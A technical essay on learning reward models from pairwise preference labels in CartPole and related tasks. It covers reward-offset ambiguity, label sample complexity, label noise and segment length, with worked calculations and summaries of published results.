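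Experiments with people support this idea, though they used a task other than CartPole. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The participants had already learned how many points each event was worth. When they were asked only which path they preferred, a rule that picked the segment with lower regret predicted 69.9% of their choices, while a rule that picked the segment with higher return predicted 54.8%.

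Such labels can also make the learned reward more helpful than the true one. If people consistently prefer upright poles to leaning ones, the reward model gives leaning poles lower rewards, so the agent's reward drops before the pole falls. Christiano and colleagues saw this benefit in the racing game Enduro, where an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same learning algorithm on the game's own score. The CartPole experiments used only synthetic labellers, so they don't show how many labels human judgement would save in that task.

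### The constant that comparisons can't fix

Even a full set of perfect rankings leaves one property of the reward undetermined. Take any reward model and add the same constant c to its output at every step. For two segments of k steps each, the new returns are

R′(A) = R(A) + kc and R′(B) = R(B) + kc,

so that

R′(A) − R′(B) = R(A) − R(B).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. Both versions of the reward model therefore predict the same probability for every pair and have the same loss on every label, so more labels can't help choose between them.

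If every episode has the same length, the constant does not change which policy is best, because every policy collects it the same number of times. Knox and colleagues point out that this is also true of tasks that never end. But if the agent's behaviour can end the episode early, the constant can reverse what the agent tries to do.

Suppose a reward model outputs +0.1 at every step. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, and with a discount of 0.99 each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Keeping the pole up forever is then worth

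0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,

while letting it fall after ten steps is worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.96.

The agent learns to balance the pole. If the reward model outputs −0.1 instead, balancing is worth −10 and dropping the pole after ten steps is worth −0.96, so the agent does better by dropping it. Labels on equal-length segments fit both reward models equally well.

A much smaller constant can cancel a lesson that the reward model has learned correctly. Suppose the reward model reproduces the failure reward exactly, except for a constant c. Its output is c on ordinary steps and c − 1 at failure. An agent that drops the pole at step n pays the penalty but avoids all the later steps, each of which would have earned c. Balancing forever is the better choice only if

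c × 0.99ⁿ / (1 − 0.99) > −0.99ⁿ⁻¹,

which simplifies to c > −0.0101, whatever the value of n. With c = −0.02, only a fiftieth of the penalty, the agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as it can. Shifting the outputs to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, happens to help in this case. Because failures are rare, the ordinary steps end up slightly above zero.

In a task where the agent should finish quickly, adding a positive constant to the reward can discourage it from finishing. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which every step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward model adds 2 to every reward, each step earns a point, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They say the problem appeared "dramatically" in their experiments, and suggest it may be one reason researchers so often use fixed-length episodes.

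Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into the same problem. They taught ten people to compare segments by total reward and gave another ten no such training. The rule of picking the segment with the higher return predicted 75.5% of the trained group's choices and 53.7% of the untrained group's. But when they fitted reward models with the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the rewards from both groups often failed to produce good behaviour, even though the trained group's labels matched the assumption much better.

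They suspected that the labels had left the constant undetermined. They had built the segments from random actions, whereas Knox and colleagues had deliberately included pairs in which one segment finished before the other. Such pairs matter because the vehicle earns nothing after its episode ends. If one segment finishes after two steps and the other continues for all three, the constant counts twice in one return and three times in the other, so it no longer cancels out.

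To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 synthetic comparisons to each group's roughly 470 labels. In each new pair, one segment reached the goal in fewer than three steps and the other was still going after three. The learned rewards then produced near-optimal behaviour more often, whichever group the labels came from and however many of them the reward model used. The improvement probably didn't come just from having more labels, because the same 50 pairs made little difference when the researchers fitted rewards by regret, which is sensitive to the constant.

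A similar change could help in CartPole. Suppose each segment covers 25 time steps, and every step after a failure counts as zero. Under the +1 reward, a segment in which the pole falls after 10 steps has a return of 10, compared with 25 if the pole stays up. The two segments no longer tie, and a label on the pair shows that the constant should be positive. Yu and colleagues got a similar effect by comparing whole episodes of different lengths, but found that cutting padded episodes into segments was ineffective.

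### How an early ending reveals the task

When episodes end early, an agent can learn what to do from the ending itself. DQN, the algorithm Clarke used, estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next. If the episode ends on that step, DQN uses the immediate reward alone, which treats everything after the ending as worth zero.

If the reward model's outputs are all positive, the agent gets more reward by keeping the pole balanced than by letting the episode end, after which it gets zero. It could therefore learn to balance the pole even with an untrained reward model.

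Clarke discovered how misleading this can be after spending a week on Acrobot. Some agents solved the task after almost no reward-model training, which Clarke at first dismissed as a fluke. Clarke later found that a reward model with random weights was sometimes enough to train an agent that solved it, which invalidated all the findings from Acrobot.

The episode ending is a likely explanation. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm, and the episode ends in success when the tip rises above a set height. If a random reward model gives mostly negative outputs, the agent does best by ending the episode quickly, which is also the task. In CartPole, the episode ends on failure, so mostly positive outputs help instead. Clarke doesn't report the signs of the outputs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

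Christiano and colleagues had already recognised the general problem in 2017 and removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments. In the simulated robot tasks, including their cart-pole, an episode no longer ended when the robot fell or left its permitted range. Instead, they added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent could learn about only through the labels. The Atari games still restarted after the player lost, but the agent received no signal that the episode had ended. They also blacked out the score, since the agent could otherwise have read the reward from the screen.

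The documentation for imitation, the library the Delft students used, strongly recommends testing reward learning only in fixed-length environments. It says this practice is common but not universal, and that most variable-length tasks are easy to convert to a fixed length.

The students' version of CartPole came from a sister project, seals. According to its *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the library also removes hidden sources of reward information from MuJoCo tasks and gives Atari games a constant length. But most of its Atari games still show the score, so a constant length doesn't remove every clue about the reward.

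The full name of its CartPole is seals/CartPole-v0, which may explain why Bǎtrîneanu used the wrong success threshold.

### Checking that the labels did the work

Success in CartPole is evidence about the labels only if the episodes had a fixed length, or if agents with untrained reward models failed under the same conditions. The policy settings, the treatment of the reward model's outputs and the number of tests during training all need to match, because a difference in any of them could explain a difference in scores.

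The baseline also needs enough runs. If an untrained reward model works with 30% of random seeds, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it never works. With 20 runs, the chance that all fail is less than 0.1%.

Clarke's first CartPole experiment included a baseline of agents with untrained reward models. Scores in that experiment tended to rise with more labels, which the early ending of episodes would not explain on its own. But Clarke ran the baseline before tuning DQN and testing the agents more often, and both changes could also have raised the baseline's scores. It is therefore less certain how much the later result, with about 30 labels, depended on the early ending.

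Yu and colleagues did not include this baseline. If the early ending alone had been enough, their methods would probably have worked with 5 comparisons as well as with 49. Still, the labels may have supplied little more than the sign of the constant.

The Delft students' agents got no help from episodes ending early, so their successes are stronger evidence that they learned from the labels. However, Makarov's 10-label result could still be luck, because there was no random-reward baseline.

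## How many comparisons a reward model needs

A comparison label with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, or 1.58 bits if "equal" is allowed as a third answer. A two-answer label carries the full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When the reward model can already predict the choice with 90% probability, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. The exact return of a segment, which Makarov tried as a control, is a number and can carry many more bits.

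Each label has two possible answers, which limits how few labels can identify a reward. Suppose that a reward for CartPole has four weights, one for each state variable, and that each weight has 16 possible values, giving 16⁴ = 65,536 possible rewards. Fifteen labels have only 32,768 possible combinations of answers, so they can't always identify the right reward. Sixteen could, but only if every label ruled out half of the remaining rewards and the labeller never made a mistake. In practice more are needed, because segments cut from an agent's episodes rarely split the possibilities so evenly, and one answer from a labeller who sometimes errs isn't conclusive.

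### The information in one comparison

Take the simplest case, a reward that is one weight w times one feature, such as how upright the pole is. Let x be the difference between segments A and B in that feature, summed over their steps. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers A as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)).

With y again 1 for a choice of A and 0 for B, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −(y − p)x. Statisticians measure how tightly a label constrains w by the average of this slope squared, which they call the Fisher information. Since y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, its average square is

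p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

so the information in one label is p(1 − p)x².

Information adds up across labels, and with enough labels the standard error of the fitted weight is about one divided by the square root of the total information. If the choices are close to even and x is 1, each label contributes 0.25, so n labels contribute n/4 and the standard error is 2/√n. The error is 0.4 at 25 labels, 0.2 at 100 and 0.1 at 400, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Going from 100 to 200 labels, as in Makarov's CartPole runs, would reduce the error by only 29%.

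Whether an error of 0.2 is small depends on w. With x = 1, the labeller's choices are close to even only when w is close to zero. If w is 0.2, the labeller picks the better segment 55% of the time, and the standard error after 100 labels is as large as w.

Larger differences between segments help up to a point. The table below assumes w = 1.

| Difference x | Chance of choosing the better segment | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
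|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 | 430 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 130 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.17 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 5,500 |

The best pairs are those on which the labeller picks the better segment about 92% of the time. Nearly identical segments produce almost random choices, which adds to the labels already lost to ties. Very different segments produce choices so predictable that they reveal little about the size of w.

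Finding the sign of w takes far fewer labels than measuring its size. With w = 1 and x = 1, the majority of 11 labels gives the correct sign 95% of the time, while measuring w to within 0.2 takes about 130 labels. If an agent mainly needs to learn that a fallen pole is worse than an upright one, a few dozen labels could be enough, even though they measure the reward poorly.

With several weights, x becomes a list of differences, one per feature, and each label constrains only the combination of weights on which its two segments differ. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out what this means for choosing pairs. They study language models, so only their general statistical results matter here. They collect the squared feature differences into a matrix and prove that it governs how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. This shortfall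 shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the error in the weights, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The shortfall shrinks faster because a small error in the weights lowers the policy's performance by an amount proportional to the error squared. The guarantee holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, which grows with the number of parameters, so it may not apply to 30 comparisons.

In simulations with a small linear model, Han and colleagues found that pairs chosen using this matrix gave better policies than random pairs when labels were few. Clarke found no significant benefit from selecting pairs in CartPole. One likely reason is that the features in the simulations were known in advance, while Clarke's reward models had to learn features from the same few labels.

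### A bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general limit on the error for a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The error is essentially the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted difference between two options, taken over the labelled pairs. The other symbols are:

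- n, the number of comparisons;
- B, a cap on the length of the weight vector, and L, a cap on the length of the feature vector;
- γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which is p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by LB;
- λ, a small positive number that deals with combinations of weights no labelled pair tests, and which can be zero if the pairs test them all;
- C, a constant for which the paper gives no value.

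With everything else fixed, the error scales as √(d/n), where d is the number of reward features and n is the number of labels. A reward with twice as many features therefore needs about twice as many labels for the same error. Zhu and colleagues note that no method can improve on this rate in general.

The bound is much less useful for calculating how many labels are needed. Take d = 4, δ = 0.05 and L = B = 1, set λ to zero, and suppose C is 1. The bound is then 2.5 at 30 labels, 1.3 at 100 and 0.43 at 1,000. With these caps, two options can differ in reward by at most 2, so even a model that rated everything equal would have an error of at most 2. The guarantee of 2.5 at 30 labels is therefore useless, although the actual error could be far smaller because the bound has to cover the worst case.

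The number of comparisons needed also depends heavily on the caps. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 875 for the same guarantee, because a larger LB allows pairs whose outcome is almost certain, and those pairs carry little information.

The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that the pairs come from a dataset collected in advance. Even then, an accurate reward on the labelled pairs doesn't ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four actions in which an agent that picks the action with the highest learned reward earns at least 0.1 less than the best action would, on average, however many comparisons it has. The reward model can overrate an action that appears in few comparisons, and the agent then chooses it.

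### Neural networks and changing policies

A neural network learns its own features, so it has no fixed number of features d, and its number of weights is a poor substitute. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reward network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which has about 134,000 weights for their cart-pole task. With 500 labels, √(d/n) would be about 16, yet the network learned a good reward from that many.

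Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for rewards that aren't linear in their weights. It has an extra term that doesn't shrink as labels are added, and they leave open how to remove it. The linear bound would still apply to a network with fixed features, where only the last layer is trained, but the CartPole experiments trained the whole network.

The usual training loop also violates the assumption about the data, because each label, even a mistaken one, can affect which segments the labeller sees later. If most of the labelled pairs come from early policies that drop the pole, the learned reward may have a small average error on those pairs but be badly wrong when the pole stays up. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending their approach to labels collected during training by choosing pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by earlier comparisons.

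Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, deal with changing policies directly by putting a program between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The program keeps one fixed trajectory as a reference and every reward function that is still consistent with the labels. When the algorithm produces a new trajectory, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on how it compares with the reference. If they do, the program returns the reward they imply without using a label. Otherwise, the labeller compares the two trajectories many times, and the program converts the share of comparisons won by the new trajectory into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

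With this program, the agent needs no more practice in the environment than it would with the true reward. The number of labels is at most of the order of

d² / (α²g²).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can be surprised before it has learned the reward, and g is the size of reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate. α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns return differences into choice probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model this slope is p(1 − p), so very predictable choices again increase the number of comparisons needed.

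"Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?" concludes that learning from preferences is not much harder in theory, because the number of labels needed depends on how complicated the reward is and not on how long the agent trains. The bound on that number can still be enormous. If we divide each of CartPole's four state variables into ten intervals and learn a separate reward for each combination of intervals and action, there are 20,000 rewards to learn. The bound grows with the square of that number, which is 400 million before the other factors are included. Another algorithm in the paper reduces this dependence on the reward's complexity, but the number of labels it needs also depends on how hard the environment's dynamics are to learn.

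### When the labels contain no errors

Labels from a perfectly consistent labeller can narrow down the reward much faster. Under standard learning theory, reducing the share of pairs the reward model misranks from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many labels if the pairs are chosen at random. Xie and colleagues prove that if the labeller sees only pairs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the target error rate, so about twice as many could be enough. Their bound also depends on how flexible the reward model is, and a network with 134,000 weights is very flexible.

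But error-free labels leave the scale of the reward undetermined. In the earlier example with one weight, if the labeller always picks the segment with more of the feature, the loss for a pair with x = 1 is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.13 at w = 2 and 0.007 at w = 5. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so there is no best value. Training increases w for as long as it runs, and the final scale depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

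The same happens whenever some setting of the weights ranks every pair as labelled, which statisticians call perfect separation. Small datasets are often separable even when the labeller makes mistakes. A linear reward can fit any set of labels if there are no more comparisons than features and no pair's feature differences are a linear combination of the others'. A network with thousands of weights can usually fit a few hundred labels, right or wrong. A near-perfect fit to the training labels is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

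A common remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose 30 labels all agree, each with x = 1, and we add (k/2)w² to the total loss. The best w is then 2.4 for k = 1, 4.2 for k = 0.1 and 6.2 for k = 0.01. Since the labels are the same each time, the penalty largely determines the scale of w. In the bound by Zhu and colleagues, the cap B limits the weights. Xie and colleagues restrict the network's output to between −1 and 1 at each step and penalise large weights.

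A wrong overall scale may do little harm if the experimenter rescales the rewards before training the policy, as Christiano and colleagues did. It can do more harm when the experimenter uses the reward models' predictions to choose which pairs to label, because models with inflated weights give probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when there is too little data to justify such confidence.

Rescaling can't recover the relative sizes of rewards, though. Wang and colleagues prove that if the labeller always picks the segment with the higher return, the labels may not determine which policy is best. Suppose segment A beats B, and B beats C. One policy always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C the other half. To tell which policy has the higher average return, we need to know whether B's return is closer to A's or C's, not just their order. Occasional mistakes would help, because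 a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model confuses segments more often when their returns are close. Comparisons with other segments can sometimes provide the missing information, but this takes more labels.

### Checking the reward model with few labels

Held-out accuracy is very uncertain when there are few comparisons to test on. If the true accuracy is 75% and there are 20 held-out pairs, the standard error is

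√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.097,

so the 95% interval is about 19 points either way. The same model could easily score anywhere from 56% to 94%. A model that guesses at random has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of the 20 right, which looks like an accuracy of 65% or better.

Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 290 held-out pairs, more than the entire label budget of many small experiments. Holding out 20 labels from a budget of 30 would leave only 10 for training. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels by splitting them into groups, holding out each group in turn and training on the rest, but it still yields only 30 predictions to count. A synthetic labeller avoids the problem because it can generate as many extra test labels as needed.

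The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is often untrue. For example, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses 1,770 test pairs, which is the number of pairs that its 60 trajectories can form. If those pairs were independent, the interval would be about 2 points either way. But if each trajectory appears in 59 pairs, one unusual trajectory can affect 59 results, and the real uncertainty is larger.

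### What wrong labels cost

Suppose the labeller gives the opposite answer in a random fraction e of comparisons. If the better segment in a pair would have been chosen with probability p, it is now chosen with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. When choices are close to even, this shrinks the effect of the weight by a factor of 1 − 2e and the information by the square of that factor. To compensate, the reward model needs about 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% error rate, 2.8 times as many at 20% and 6.3 times as many at 30%.

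This is how much labelling errors raise the number of comparisons needed when the fitting method allows for them correctly. Xie and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. Their cart-pole task is harder than ordinary CartPole because the pole starts hanging down, and the agent must swing it up and balance it near the middle of the track. A synthetic labeller compared 50-step segments using the true reward, and a random share of its answers were flipped. They used a planner that simulates many possible action sequences and picks actions according to the learned reward. They didn't train a policy, so unstable policy training can't explain the results.

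Their own method uses each label to remove every reward function that disagrees with it. If all labels are correct, the true reward function always remains, but one false label removes it permanently. The method therefore processes labels in batches of ten and allows some disagreement. For an expected false-label rate of up to 20%, it keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight of the ten labels. The method maintains 16 reward networks and requests a label only if at least five disagree with the rest.

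For comparison, three reward networks were fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, following PEBBLE. The planner scored 148.6 when it used the true reward. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five runs.

| False labels | Bradley–Terry baseline | Batch cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143.3 ± 8.3 | 137.8 ± 7.9 |
| 10% | 101.4 ± 39.2 | 137.0 ± 8.5 |
| 20% | 52.3 ± 26.8 | 130.7 ± 2.0 |
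| 30% | 42.8 ± 23.3 | 111.3 ± 16.8 |

The baseline did slightly better than batch cutting with clean labels, but the difference is within the spread of the runs. With 30% false labels, the baseline lost 70% of its return, while batch cutting lost 19%.

The number of labels varied across the table. The listed settings give 50 batches (500 queries) for clean labels and 80 batches (800 queries) for 20% false labels, but no number for 10% or 30%. By the rough calculation above, 800 labels with 20% errors are worth about 290 clean ones. Batch cutting still scored 131 with those 800 labels, so it probably needed fewer than 500 clean ones.

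The baseline's settings may have made it unusually sensitive to false labels. The experimenters multiplied return differences by 10 in cart-pole before converting them to probabilities, but by 3 in the walking and standing tasks. A higher multiplier implies that the labeller almost never errs on a clear pair, so each false label has more influence on the fit. When 30% of labels were false, the baseline lost between 35% and 38% of its return in the other two tasks, about half the loss in cart-pole. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and the experimenters did not run cart-pole with a lower multiplier.

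The experimenters also gave batch cutting an advantage by setting its tolerance to the true share of false labels, which a real user would not know. They tried other tolerances only in the walking task, with 20% false labels. A tolerance of 30% made little difference, but a tolerance of zero reduced performance sharply, so overestimating the error rate seems safer than underestimating it.

Human mistakes may be less damaging than these random flips. People are most likely to err when two segments look alike, and ranking such a pair wrongly does little harm to the reward model. Random flips affect obvious pairs just as often, including those where one pole is upright and the other has fallen.

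## How long the compared segments should be

Published experiments have used very different segment lengths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used about three steps on their delivery grid, Christiano and colleagues used 15 to 60 in their robot tasks, and the imitation library defaults to 100.

A longer segment is more likely to contain something worth judging, such as a fall or a recovery. But the labeller still gives one answer, and the reward model has to divide the credit for it among more steps. The best length also depends on whether the experimenter is short of labels or of time to watch segments.

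### A worked example

Suppose the single weight in the previous section's reward is 0.1, and segment A has one more unit of the feature than segment B at every step. Over k steps, the summed gap is k and the return difference is 0.1k. The information in one label is p(1 − p) times the square of the summed gap, or p(1 − p)k².

| Steps per segment | Return difference | Chance of choosing the better segment | Information per label | Information per 1,000 steps watched |
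|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5.9 | 590 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 20 | 980 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 34 | 1,120 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 44 | 910 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 17 | 170 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.45 | 2 |

If the number of labels is fixed, segments of 24 steps are best. Longer segments help up to that length because the gap is squared, but beyond it the labeller's choice becomes too predictable.

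The last column applies if the number of labelled steps is fixed instead. Each comparison shows two segments, so 1,000 steps are enough for 500 one-step comparisons but only ten 50-step comparisons. The best length is then about 15 steps, because beyond that the extra information from a longer segment doesn't make up for having fewer labels.

When a person does the labelling, the limit is their time, which falls between these two cases. Christiano and colleagues found that their labellers needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that for longer clips the time grew roughly linearly with length. They chose the shortest clips in that linear range. In the example, if understanding a pair takes as long as judging 20 steps of it, the best length is about 20 steps.

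The best length depends on the reward, which the experimenter doesn't know yet. For a fixed number of labels, it would be about 5 steps with a weight of 0.5 and 120 steps with a weight of 0.02. The experimenter can roughly check the chosen length by showing the labeller some pairs twice. At the best length, the two answers should agree about 85% of the time, provided the labeller doesn't remember the first one. Much higher agreement suggests that the segments are too long for measuring the weight, and agreement near 50% suggests that they are too short.

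The calculation assumes that the gap is the same at every step, only one weight is unknown, the labels are independent and the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model. Real segments break all of these assumptions to some extent, so the shape of the trade-off is more useful than the figure of 24.

### Labellers who never err

A labeller who makes no errors picks segment A at every length in the table. A one-step pair therefore gives the same label as a 100-step pair, and neither reveals the size of the weight. Longer segments then lose no information but add none, so the shortest are best if the number of labelled steps is limited.

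With more than one weight, segment length matters again even when the labels have no errors. Knox and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of summed rewards can fail to identify the best policy at any fixed segment length. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can leave a task immediately for a reward of −2 or take a two-step route out. The route is better if each step gives −0.75, for a total of −1.5, but worse if each step gives −1.5, for a total of −3.

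A labeller who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because one step of the route always has a smaller penalty than leaving immediately. Two-step segments would separate the cases if steps after the exit count as zero. But the same problem would then appear with a three-step route, and longer segments would have it with longer routes. Occasional errors would help here too, by showing how close two penalties are.

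### Differences that cancel

In the worked example, segment A is better at every step. If A is better at some steps and worse at others, the gaps partly cancel in the sum. In the extreme case where the gap alternates between +1 and −1, the gaps sum to zero over any even number of steps, so making the segments longer doesn't help.

More realistically, the gap at each step is +1 or −1 at random. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the length, so a 100-step segment has a typical gap of 10 instead of 100. With a weight of 0.1, one label carries on average about 2.3 units of information at 10 steps, 5 at 24 steps and 14 at 100 steps. The information per label is still rising at 100 steps, but the information per step watched falls slowly as segments get longer.

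This matches what Christiano and colleagues found with human labellers. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. In the worked example, a constant gap would produce this pattern only between 15 and 24 steps, but random gaps produce it over a much wider range of lengths.

People also need a rule for weighing good moments against bad ones within a clip. For a cart with two linked pendulums, Christiano and colleagues told labellers that being high for part of a clip and low for the rest was worse than staying at an intermediate height throughout. Without this instruction, labellers might have disagreed about mixed clips, and longer clips are more likely to be mixed.

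### Finding the step that mattered

Fitting pushes the predicted reward of every step in a segment equally hard, so the reward model needs many comparisons to learn which step matters. Suppose that in 20 comparisons, the losing segment always contains a fall and the preferred one never does. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the reward model has a separate output for each state and that every harmless state appears in one randomly chosen segment of each pair.

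The 20 labels each lower the output for the fallen pole. They raise the output for a harmless state about ten times and lower it about ten times, so the changes mostly cancel. But a given harmless state has a 2% chance of being in the losing segment at least 15 times, which lowers its output by a net amount at least half as large as the fall's.

A losing 10-step segment has nine steps besides the fall. If these are nine harmless states, we expect about 0.2 of them to get as much blame as the fall by chance. A 100-step segment has 99 other steps, and we expect about two. More labels would reduce the problem, because the blame on the fall grows in proportion to the number of labels, while chance imbalances grow only with the square root of that number.

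More labels of the same kind can't help the reward model distinguish between states that always appear together. If every losing segment shows the pole at 11° just before it falls, the model gives the leaning pole as low a reward as the fall. This can be useful in CartPole as an early warning. A longer segment may also contain the upright pole from the start of the episode. The model will give that state a low reward too, unless upright poles also appear in the preferred segments.

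A neural network complicates this because it gives similar outputs to similar states. That can average out some of the blame that states receive by accident, but it can also spread blame from states where the pole is leaning to states where it is upright.

### Short and long segments in CartPole

In the earlier example of 60-step episodes judged by the failure reward, a 10-step segment had 51 possible starting positions. Only one of these included the failure, so only about 4 of 100 labels ranked one segment above the other. A longer segment has fewer possible starting positions, and one of them still includes the failure, so it is more likely to include the failure.

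A 50-step segment can start at 11 positions in a 60-step episode, and about 17 of 100 labels rank one segment above the other, while the rest are ties. A 59-step segment can start at only two positions, so half of the pairs are ranked. A 60-step segment is a whole episode with a return of −1, so every pair is a tie.

Segments of 59 steps would be best for avoiding ties, but both would show nearly a whole episode, including the pole starting to lean, and the reward model would have to identify the one step out of 59 that made the difference.

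How episodes are cut into segments also matters. Dividing each 60-step episode into six separate 10-step segments puts the failure in one segment in six, compared with one in 51 when segments of the same length can start anywhere. By the formula for ties, 100 labels then rank about 28 pairs instead of 4.

A policy that pushes at random usually drops the pole after about 20 steps, so its episodes are far too short for the imitation library's default 100-step segments. By default, the library also stops with an error if it detects episodes of different lengths. An experimenter can turn this check off, but the code that cuts random segments still discards any episode shorter than a segment, and raises an error if none is long enough. With 100-step segments, the reward model would therefore be trained on almost none of the early falls that make up most of a new policy's episodes.

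The seals version of CartPole avoids this problem because every episode lasts 500 steps, but longer segments do little to reduce ties. In the earlier example of a pole that falls at step 20 and stays down, about 4% of 10-step segments and 5% of 100-step segments include an upright pole.

Long segments also use up stored behaviour quickly. Thirty comparisons, each between two 100-step segments, contain 6,000 steps. Imitation can use the same step in more than one segment, so its documentation suggests collecting more steps than the comparisons need. Otherwise, the segments may overlap heavily, and their labels would then repeat some of the same information.

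### Labellers who look ahead

So far, the labeller has followed the usual Bradley–Terry assumption and compared segments A and B only by the rewards inside them. Knox and colleagues call this the partial return model. Their regret model keeps the same formula but replaces the difference in summed reward (A's minus B's) with the difference in regret (B's minus A's).

The regret model changes which steps a short segment needs to contain. Suppose the pole falls at the end of a 60-step episode, and even a perfect controller couldn't have saved it after step 50. Under the failure reward with endless episodes, all the regret belongs to step 50. Of the 51 possible 10-step segments, ten contain that step, while only one contains the fall. With a hundred labels, about 32 pairs would then have a preferred segment, instead of 4.

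A segment that starts after step 50 has zero regret, even if it shows the fall, because nothing the agent did in those last ten steps could have prevented it. Regret labels therefore help locate the mistake, whereas labels based on summed reward locate the resulting fall. Someone who dislikes seeing the pole fall would not label these segments the way the regret model predicts.

The regret model also solves the problem of the two-step route, because it assigns regret only to steps in the worse option, whether that is taking the route or leaving immediately. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited set of regret-based comparisons identifies the best policies at any segment length, including a single step.

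Single-step comparisons of rewards also contain no information about how much the labeller discounts later rewards, because each segment has no later rewards. This matters less in CartPole, where experimenters normally choose the discount themselves, unless they want to learn it from the labels.

Instructions can push labellers towards one model or the other. Christiano and colleagues told theirs to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This instruction fits the summed-reward model, but it makes a short clip of a pole about to fall less informative than it could be.

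### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

Christiano and colleagues compared their usual segments with single steps in the simulated robot tasks, using 700 synthetic labels and averaging five runs. They found that single steps performed much worse and concluded that matching the segments' results would take significantly more comparisons.

The longer segments gave the reward model much more behaviour to learn from. 700 pairs of single steps contain 1,400 steps, while 700 pairs of 15-step to 60-step segments contain between 21,000 and 84,000. The result is good evidence that one step is too short when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show which length is best, because the experiment included no lengths between 1 and 15 steps.

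Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, also varied segment length, with the data fixed at 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. Their method uses the regret model to train a policy directly from comparisons, with no reward model. They varied the length on only one task, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, and reported the results as a plot without numbers, so the experiment gives no general figure for the best length. Their other robot-arm experiments used 64-step segments, and they note that long segments need a lot of memory during training.

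Hejna and colleagues also found that, with 5,000 segments, having labellers compare each segment more often helped their method in five of six tasks. The extra comparisons were less helpful to a method that first fits a reward model, and sometimes made it worse. In a door-opening task, that method's reward-model loss was near zero with two comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16. They suspect the reward model underfit because they kept settings tuned for 10,000 comparisons. Reusing segments adds labels without new behaviour, so a small experiment would still need enough different segments to cover both good and bad balancing.

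### Experiments and theory with a fixed number of steps

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study a labeller who rates each segment separately with a thumbs up or down. They divide every episode into equal segments, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's summed reward. Their main result concerns the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The upper bound on this loss contains the factor

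exp(L · r / 2),

where L is the segment length and r is the largest possible size of the reward at one step. For r = 0.1, the factor is about 1.6 at 10 steps, 12 at 50 steps and 148 at 100 steps. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential growth in the worst case.

As in the worked example, long segments can make the labeller's answers too predictable, here because the summed reward is very large or very small. Comparing two segments reduces this problem because only the difference between their summed rewards matters. Two long segments can both have high summed rewards that are close enough for the choice to be informative.

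Du and colleagues label segments covering every step of every episode, whatever the segment length, so shorter segments require more labels. A 500-step episode needs 10 labels with 50-step segments and 50 labels with 10-step segments. Their result therefore supports using shorter segments when labels are easy to collect, but not when an experimenter can collect only 30.

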